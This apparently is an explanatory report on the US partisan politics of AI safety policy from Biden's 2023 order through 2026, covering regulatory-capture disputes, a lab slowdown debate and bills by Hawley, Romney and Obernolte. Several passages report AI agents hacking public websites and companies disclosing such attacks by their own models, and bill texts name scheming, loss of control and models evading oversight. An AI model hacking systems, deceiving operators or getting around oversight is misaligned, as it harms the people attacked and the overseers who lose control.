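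Rounds, one of Schumer's two Republican partners, objected too. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, he told Politico in *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), and he doubted that Congress had written the act for this purpose. Though he opposed Biden's method, he kept working with Schumer on AI legislation and put his name to the roadmap four months later.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes emerging technologies, gave the fullest legal argument against the order at the March hearing, which the House Oversight Committee titled *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He said the Defense Production Act lets a president deal with threats to industry's ability to supply what national defence needs. He argued that American companies were in no danger of producing too little AI, and that collecting their test results would not make them produce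 more. He also argued that the act did not let Biden skip ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. Chilson counted 136 reports, guidance documents and other products that the order required, and calculated that it was 88 times as long as the median executive order.

Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, disputed the security case by citing a Brookings fellow's warning that the reports would give foreign hackers a "target list" of American AI companies. She then turned to speech, asking whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, "even those concerning politics or religion", and bringing up the FBI's treatment of Hunter Biden's laptop as Russian disinformation.

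The four subjects on which the order specifically demanded results did not include politics or religion. But the question had some basis, because the order's general definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Within one round of questions, Mace had connected a rule about weapons and cyber attacks to the Republican grievance over online content.

The equity rules received less attention at the hearing. Thierer complained about the Defense Production Act before telling the subcommittee that the order's language on "algorithmic discrimination" opened the door to regulation that Congress had not authorised. Trump and his party's platform writers stressed ideology more. According to Brookings, Trump later said that Biden had established "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" in AI.

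### The bundling argument

Some people who accept that the order did damage think its breadth was the problem. They argue that because Biden put tests for pathogens and cyber attacks in the same document as guidance on tenant screening and lending, anyone who disliked the equity rules had a reason to reject the whole order.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a similar process in the states. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, though the sample resembled legislators as a whole. Support was broad in both parties, and legislators and their allies maintained it partly by steering AI away from subjects that already divided the parties. Cooperation became harder as AI grew attached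 to issues that one party "owned", such as consumer protection or racial politics. On that account, the president made a partisan fight more likely by linking AI to racial equity.

The people who worry about catastrophe and those who worry about bias were often different people. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that AI "doomers" fit better on the right than on the left. He placed critics concerned with AI ethics on the progressive left and said they did not believe AI was about to become as powerful as doomers expected. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised safety advocates to keep a neutral relationship with the ethics movement, on the grounds that association with it was one of the most plausible ways for safety to become partisan. The essay, which disclaimed any expertise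 on the subject, still judged that safety had mostly avoided this, even after the Paris summit.

Yet bundling explains the campaign rhetoric much better than it explains the objections in Congress. If Biden had issued only the reporting rules, Republicans could not easily have accused him of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". But Rounds, McMorris Rodgers and Chilson would still have objected to his use of the Defense Production Act.

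Conservatives could also apply the word "radical" to the catastrophic-risk side. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), published in the conservative magazine The Federalist, singled out the AI Safety Institute and its new head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on keeping AI systems under human control. It objected to his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to catastrophic risks.

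Many supporters of the order would not have wanted to split it up. Turner Lee said its drafters had combined the issues intentionally. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, a drafter of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights described the order as part of a wider effort towards a fairer society. The Blueprint centred on discrimination and privacy, so Republicans had grounds to associate Biden's AI policy with civil rights a year before the October 2023 order.

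### Self-criticism from safety advocates

Some of the strongest supporters of rules against catastrophic risk agreed with part of Thierer's argument. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. In a discussion of his 2025 post *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he complained that safety advocates had ignored his advice to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties. Executive orders don't have co-sponsors, but he also thought it careless to push for one that only one party supported.

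Green-Lowe also thought the advocates had given up too much for what the order achieved. Under the order, a company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway, so reducing the risk substantially would have required further laws. He argued that advocates had made those laws harder to pass by going around Congress. Another participant replied that the order had drawn attention to safety tests, and that a company that has to report bad results has a strong incentive to fix the problems.

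A third participant blamed Biden's support for the proposals rather than his use of an executive order. Advocates had taken technical proposals to whoever was in power, and Biden's adoption of some of them was "enough to create lasting Republican opposition". If that is right, a law that Biden championed and signed might have met the same opposition.

Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition was deeply held. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. He had first-hand knowledge, but he was also raising money to continue his group's work in Congress, which gave him a reason to be hopeful.

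His rule about co-sponsors would not have been enough by itself. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, published a licensing framework together in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it.

### Whether Trump would have repealed any Biden order

Trump singled out Biden's AI order for repeal, though he revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once and might have revoked a narrower AI order too. Thierer told Lawfare that repealing it was the "one singular promise" on AI that Trump's administration brought into office.

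Trump was also slower to act on a second Biden order on AI, about building data centres. The Cato Institute pointed out that it required new centres to use clean energy, a condition that clashed with Trump's views on wind power. Yet Trump left it off the list of orders he revoked on his first day, and revoked it only in July 2025, when he issued his own order on data-centre permits. Biden had signed it in his last week in office, too late for anyone to campaign against it. The difference in timing suggests that a measure's prominence in the campaign affected how quickly Trump removed it, whatever it contained.

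The AI Safety Institute did not end with the order because it rested on older Commerce Department powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explained in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. It continued under a new name. Thierer acknowledged that some people in Congress and industry wanted to keep something like it.

### Technology donors and the fight over online speech

Another explanation is the money that technology investors put into politics. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, criticised efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", TIME reported. Biden's order measured training runs in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations. Horowitz said his firm would support "like-minded candidates" and oppose those who would hold back American technology. His partner Marc Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign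 after Biden's efforts to regulate large technology companies, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. In June 2024 Trump said that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million.

That money came too late to explain the pledge Trump made in Iowa on 2 December 2023. It may have helped turn the pledge into party policy and shape what Trump did in office, although Cruz was already arguing that AI rules would hurt innovation before any of these donations. The order itself may also have pushed some investors towards Trump, since Horowitz was complaining partly about its threshold. They had other quarrels with Biden's administration as well, notably over cryptocurrency.

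Elon Musk does not fit this explanation well. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in August 2024, a month after endorsing Trump, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. UnHerd, a British magazine, described him as a possible moderating influence on a White House where the people with the most power over AI policy wanted the fastest possible AI development.

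The Republican campaign against online content moderation fits the Iowa pledge much better, because Trump presented cancelling the order as a way to stop censorship. Thierer had predicted something like this in comments to a reporter, which appear in the R Street Institute's *Washington’s new AI push could be derailed by old social media fights*. He expected the left to call AI discriminatory and the right to call it "woke", and said the social media culture wars were about to "morph into the AI culture wars". His prediction did not depend on an executive order. If he was right, Biden's order gave Republicans a convenient target in a dispute that would have reached AI anyway.

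### What the timing can show

Republicans began attacking the order within weeks, so it almost certainly became a partisan symbol. It is much harder to tell whether it also turned Republicans against preventing catastrophic harm. Biden signed it a year before a presidential election, when each party was looking for ways to set itself apart from the other, and there is no way to know how the campaign would have gone without the order.

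In the state research, Jacobson and colleagues also saw signs of fewer openings for bipartisan AI policy from 2022 onwards, before Biden acted. They found that soft agreements turned into disputes when legislators proposed stronger policy tools. A binding federal law would have been such a tool, so working through Congress might have delayed the split rather than prevented it.

Trump's policy in 2026 partly tests whether Republicans objected to Biden's measures or to Biden. In May, Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported that his officials were considering policies broadly similar to those they had criticised. Trump then signed an order asking the leading companies to let the government review new models for cyber and national-security threats 30 days before release, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. Companies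 may decline this request, whereas Rounds and Mace had objected to Biden's use of an emergency law to compel companies. A Republican could therefore oppose Biden's rules and accept Trump's without changing principles.

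## The view that safety warnings serve ideology or company interests

Thierer and Rounds objected mainly to how Biden made AI policy. Other critics distrust the warnings of catastrophic risk behind it. They think the people who issue those warnings want political control over AI, protection from competitors, or both. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist and later Trump donor, made this case in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, before Biden signed the order. He compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them money. He argued that the AI campaign likewise included sincere believers in doom and executives who would profit if the government shielded them from competition.

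Critics have since made four claims:

- safety rules bring in content control and left-wing values
- large companies want rules that shut out rivals
- a well-funded network with ties to the Biden administration promotes alarm
- slowing down hands the lead in AI to China

All four claims could be true and the danger could still be real, because a company can profit from a rule against a genuine hazard. But legislators who can't evaluate the science often go by what they think of the people presenting it.

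### Content control and left-wing values

Brian Chau runs Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to most AI regulation. After Trump's victory in November 2024, he argued that safety warnings serve ideology. In *Trump’s AI vision*, published by Blaze Media, he complained that Biden had put equity, climate change and "hypothetical existential risks" into one order. He wanted Trump to ban the equity, climate and "AI safety" goals, audits and nonprofits tied to it, to stop the creation of "new censorship tools". He made no exception for tests of weapons risks.

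Chau's argument depends on a chain of influence in which Biden set equity goals and agencies turned them into guidance. The AI Safety Institute then examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave the companies advice that the public could not see. In his account, developers trained their models to score well on bias tests, and the models favoured the left as a result. His best-known example was Google's Gemini, which had drawn black Nazis and female founding fathers. He also cited July 2024 research that found language models leaned towards the Democratic presidential nominee.

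His evidence that chatbots lean left was stronger than his evidence that Biden's order caused it. He blamed a Google paper that he dated to early 2023, months before Biden signed the order. Years earlier, academic researchers had published the three bias tests he named, including WinoBias and RealToxicityPrompts. The order's equity section also placed no duty on model developers. Google's staff seem to have made these choices themselves, which may reflect their politics but reveals little about safety rules.

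His worry about private pressure from officials was more reasonable. He compared such pressure to the dispute in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials urging social media companies to remove posts, and asked that agencies publish all the feedback they give to AI developers. People who want the government to test models for weapons risks could accept this disclosure without losing anything they care about.

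The clearest case of the government taking an interest in a model's politics came later, under the Republicans. Trump's Action Plan told agencies to buy only "objective" language models, and 404 Media reported that Anthropic had promised the administration that its AI was not "woke". So Chau was right that officials can use their power over AI companies to influence what a model says, but they did it through purchasing, without needing a safety rule.

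Ted Cruz wrote an amendment to the Future of AI Innovation Act to keep equity-based standards out of federal AI policy, which Chau noted with approval. The bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, so a Republican who objected only to the equity standards could have voted for the institute with that amendment attached.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. A safety rule can have this effect without anyone intending it, because the cost of complying doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they take up 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion and 50% at a company earning $10 million.

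David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage. He was responding to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. In it, Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and asked companies to be open about what they were building. On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

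Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in a published statement that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing", as quoted by Crypto News Navigator. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei also aligned himself with Vice President Vance. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably did little to persuade Republicans that the company was nonpartisan.

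Amodei's best answer concerned SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic had endorsed. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold removes most of the advantage of size, because the startup in the example above would pay nothing.

The record on earlier rules is mixed. It fits the capture theory best in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing tends to protect companies that already hold licences. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety-plan bill that Musk supported, while Anthropic cautiously supported the amended version. Andreessen's firm also fought the bill, which put three of the largest AI developers on the same side as the investors who accuse large developers of wanting regulation.

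By September 2026 there was more evidence for the charge. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes OpenAI pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Anthropic also wanted government regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had spent years trying to catch up with both companies, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Someone who suspected regulatory capture would expect roughly this pattern, with the leaders asking for rules and a challenger resisting them.

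Some Republicans have said that companies seek regulation to limit competition. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said he had heard "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to "lock us into market dominance and stop any new competitors". Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation were telling him they wanted no competition. Vance's description of AI companies appears in the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The title of Timothy Carney's *Big AI teams up with Big Government* (2026) suggests that the conservative columnist made a similar complaint.

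Whether a federal rule would favour the leading companies depends mostly on its details. Testing requirements with no size threshold would burden a small developer more than OpenAI, but the same requirements with SB 53's threshold would not apply to the small developer. The critics' complaints about the leading companies are therefore a better reason to read a bill's definitions closely than to reject it.

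Anthropic's relations with the administration got worse in February 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A company that cared only about winning government favours would probably have agreed to these uses.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

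In November 2025, Sacks widened his accusation, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. By her count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk, and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source.

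The idea that AI safety was a hostile movement was circulating among technology investors before the post and before it became a Republican position. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, self-described effective accelerationists, who wanted AI developed as fast as possible, decided that effective altruists had plotted the firing. One of them wrote "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt" in a reply quoted by Fortune (2023), two weeks before Trump's pledge in Iowa.

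Weiss-Blatt is right that a small number of donors pay for much of the field. The accusers could add that some of these donors also owned part of a company that sells AI, since Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's FTX all invested early in Anthropic.

Anthropic also has ties to the Biden administration. It hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at Biden's National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company. Kelly's institute had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, and in any other industry conservatives would have complained about an official moving to a company under her scrutiny. But all three made these moves after leaving government, and the moves are evidence of shared views and a revolving door rather than of a joint campaign.

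Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that it supported nonpartisan work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made it sound. The groups on Weiss-Blatt's map include nonprofits, university laboratories and blogs. They use similar language, which could come from coordination or from reading one another.

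The $1 billion is also a poor measure of spending on publicity, because it includes research. Open Philanthropy has funded technical work on making models behave as their developers intend, and those grants do not pay anyone to take a position.

Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. The two countries differ in their press, censorship and recent economic history, so the poll can't isolate the effect of a few donors. Adelstein's stronger objection was that most people worry about the risks of cheating, bias and job loss, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the donors' money had shaped American opinion, more Americans should share the donors' particular fear.

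Opponents of AI regulation also have industry money. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposed state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Election spending influences legislators more directly than a grant to a university laboratory does. Brockman's position later became harder to classify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by 30 November 2026 Brockman and Altman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

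Sacks has faced the same question about his motives. In November 2025 the New York Times published a long profile of his business interests and decisions in office. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) quoted its passage saying that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, considered Sacks a "quintessential example" of ethical conflicts. Andreessen replied on X that Sacks was "a credit to our nation", Gizmodo reported. Bannon is on the right, so Republicans also disagree over who profits from AI policy.

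### The argument that labs can slow themselves down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, and the warnings became national news. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He proposed that the leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so competitors could discuss a coordinated slowdown.

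Sacks had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He replied on 13 September that the companies were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". He wrote that they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks questioned the independence of METR, an outside evaluator of AI models.

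In interviews the next day, Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and told Bloomberg that the companies seemed to be bargaining over a basic duty. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg interview, reports that he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that companies should face lawsuits over unsafe models. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". The July letter is evidence against orchestration as an explanation for the wider alarm, because more than a thousand people at four competing companies had signed it weeks earlier to raise the same concern, including some at Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown.

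Conservatives quickly took up the main argument. Townhall told the companies in a headline that they didn't need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that the laboratories could slow down without Congress (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Rick Scott said bluntly, "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family."

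The companies usually answer that restraint by one of them changes little. Suppose five laboratories are racing and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6%. If one stops, the chance falls only to about 7.8%, and that laboratory loses its customers and researchers to the other four. If all five stop, the risk from them disappears. Each could sincerely prefer that outcome and still keep racing, because none can bring it about alone. Under these assumptions, Amodei's appeal to government would make sense even if he had no wish to hurt a competitor.

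Sacks replied that the industry is a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two companies can reach an agreement much more easily than five. Some people who fear AI have made nearly the same point. Grace, who writes on the AI Impacts blog, asked why a pause should be so hard when Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say the danger is great. She wondered whether they couldn't get everyone else they needed to cooperate and work out how to verify it. Her question had become a practical one by September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI, along with leaders at Google, were calling for a slower pace.

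Sacks told the companies to agree on a limit but objected to the legal protection they wanted for doing so. Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less, whatever their purpose. He apparently thought the companies could make a safety agreement under existing law. If he was wrong, he was asking them to take a legal risk that the government could remove. Still, "cartel" was a fair description of the proposal's form, and an exemption limited to safety, with officials present at the talks, would address more of his objection than a general one.

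His preferred tool, product liability, takes effect after harm has occurred. It works well for most faulty products, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and a court can't undo an engineered pandemic.

Altman partly accepted the challenge. On 15 September he wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). He said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) are costly. This supports Sacks on one point, that a laboratory can delay a release or pay for more testing whenever it likes. Any laboratory that blames its competitors for its own failure to do so deserves some suspicion.

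Sacks, who had called safety warnings fear-mongering, also accepted more regulation than his language suggested. He told Bloomberg that the United States should have some transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also favoured having outsiders check their work. Independence is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because an evaluator with a desk and a badge at Anthropic may come to think like an employee.

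### The race with China

Sacks's other main argument is that fear will make the United States lose its lead. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism about AI could cause the country to lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump summarized the stakes in September as "Whoever wins AI wins".

The free-market R Street Institute argued in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, written on the day of the Paris speech, that layers of cautious regulation would cripple Western companies. Autocratic governments would then fill the gap and influence what people around the world could say through AI products. The institute called the recent success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a "wake-up call". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, applied the argument to the states and warned that the United States could fall behind if Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia adopted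 European-style rules.

The argument that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China is stronger against some rules than others. It is difficult to see how the reports that Biden required from developers could have that effect. Fifty different state laws might do more to reduce the lead, but that is as much a reason to pass one federal law as to pass none. The argument is strong against a deliberate slowdown, because a Chinese laboratory that kept going would gain on every American one that paused.

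Amodei's plan tries to deal with this by having the United States and other democracies coordinate before approaching authoritarian governments. He admitted that winning China's cooperation would be hard. China had already called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China suspects the companies of wanting to hold it back, while Trump's allies suspect that smaller competitors are the target.

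Altman answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, told Raw Story that American companies shouldn't slow down, because China wasn't, but that they should put their engineering effort into safety. He also wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products that they planned to sell.

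The claim that whoever wins the AI race comes out ahead assumes that the winner can control what it has built. People who expect the winner to have that control will want the United States to win, while those who fear a loss of control will think it could happen to an American laboratory as well as a Chinese one. Some advocates of safety rules have also used the rivalry with China to argue for those rules.

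Sacks's two main arguments also conflict. If slowing American frontier AI development would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or OpenAI and Anthropic chose it. Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but a day later he opposed an industry-wide slowdown when he spoke to Bloomberg, so his advice to them seems more like a dare than a policy proposal.

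## The Republican lawmakers who kept catastrophic risk on the agenda

A few Republican lawmakers thought Congress had to act, while Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the AI companies to restrain themselves. From late 2024 these lawmakers proposed bills, usually with a Democrat, that would make companies submit their models to tests, report serious incidents or build in a way to shut a model down.

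### Mitt Romney's licensing bill

Mitt Romney of Utah, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2024, weeks before he left the Senate. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, joined him, along with the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan and the independent Angus King. They wanted a new office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and to license them before release. This went further than Biden's order, which had only asked companies for reports and which the Republican platform had called "dangerous" five months earlier.

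Romney kept bias and online content out of the bill, so it contained little of what Republicans had mocked in Biden's order. He was concerned with people misusing AI to cause mass harm and did not try to address systems that escape human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The bill is weak evidence of Republican opinion, since Romney was retiring and had long been at odds with Trump, though Jerry Moran, who also backed it, was staying in the Senate.

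### Josh Hawley and compulsory testing

Josh Hawley is harder to dismiss as an outsider. He is a populist conservative who won a second term in November 2024, and in September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill much stronger than Biden's order. Under S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would test advanced models as follows:

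1. The department sets up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
2. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must take part. On request, it must hand over the model's code, training data and weights, and details of how it was built.
3. Testers attack the model with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors", partly in classified conditions, to estimate how likely it is to cause an "adverse AI incident".
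4. The developer receives a formal report on the risks they found.
5. Within 360 days the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it must update every year.
6. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A developer that refuses to take part may not release its model, and violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download counts as a release.

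Hawley's S. 2938 uses the same computing-power threshold as Biden's order, which Hawley's party had promised to repeal, but it asks for more. Biden wanted companies to explain how they guarded their models' weights, whereas S. 2938 would let the government demand the weights themselves. The Energy Department has long experience of guarding such secrets because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The bill would also make the threshold harder to change. Biden let the Commerce Department replace it, but under S. 2938 a new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. That would protect companies from a zealous official, but it could leave the law out of date if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

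The bill would require developers to take part in the tests but, like Biden's order, would not require them to pass. If the testers concluded that a model would help terrorists attack a power grid, the company could still release it. The department would have to recommend standards and licensing rules in its plan, and Congress would then decide whether to adopt them.

Hawley and Blumenthal defined an adverse incident mostly in terms of catastrophic risk. Their list includes weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (a system deceiving its operators) and loss of control, as well as "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It omits discrimination, which their 2023 framework had covered. The definition of loss of control is so broad that, read literally, it covers any system that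 "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", including a customer-service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy. This breadth does little harm, because the fines are for refusing to take part rather than for having an incident.

Few Republican bills have taken the most extreme fears about AI as seriously as Hawley's. It would have the Energy Department advise Congress on whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". The department would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Hawley sponsored the bill seven months after Vance complained about "hand-wringing about safety".

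In November 2025, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker listed one Democratic co-sponsor and no Republicans for Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took up the idea in 2026, when her office published a long draft AI bill. It included an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" whose section headings match those of S. 2938. The draft also covers children's use of AI companions, which Hawley has written bills about.

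In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and concluded that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley criticized the administration less than the companies. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said he was glad officials were already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it." He could therefore present the bill as making Trump's policy permanent, which is easier to ask of Republicans than restoring Biden's.

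### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing on hacking by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. AI companies had recently disclosed several such attacks by their own models. The day before the hearing, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed what he called a "morally binding" commitment to safety values.

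Hawley had announced a liability bill that same day. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), companies would be liable for recklessly designing an agent, and users for recklessly deploying one. Criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to both. If an agent crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Sacks had also said he preferred product liability to an approval process, but Hawley wanted compulsory tests as well, so that somebody outside the company looks at a model before it does any damage.

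Recklessness is hard to prove, because a bank suing over an attack would normally have to show that the company knew its agent posed a serious risk and ignored it. Under strict liability, which the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended to the senators, the bank would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Ohm also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a test designed for human criminals. The recent disclosures might make Hawley's recklessness standard easier to meet, because a company that has reported its own models breaking into other systems can hardly claim it couldn't foresee the danger.

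Hawley took testimony from people Sacks distrusted, including the president of METR, an evaluator whose independence Sacks had questioned two weeks earlier, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Hobbhahn wanted companies to have evaluators work inside them while they develop and use models, and to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. Hawley also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

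The other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly did not follow Hawley. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa talked about keeping ahead of China. Ashley Moody of Florida came closest to him, asking about incident reporting and ways for companies to share information, though she was most worried about fraud and harm to children.

### Jay Obernolte and the national rulebook

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, co-chaired the House task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force published its report in December 2024. By 2026 Obernolte also led the House Republican Policy Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* described his bill as the Republicans' best chance of passing federal AI rules before the midterm elections.

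Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its first title dealt with frontier AI and with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The rest covered a wide range of subjects, including a study of content moderation, a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

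The draft's main duties would apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same size threshold as California's SB 53. These companies would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that more than 50 people would die or be injured, or that property damage would exceed $1 billion. The frameworks would have to cover how the company protects secret model weights, responds to serious incidents, and handles risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model would get around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

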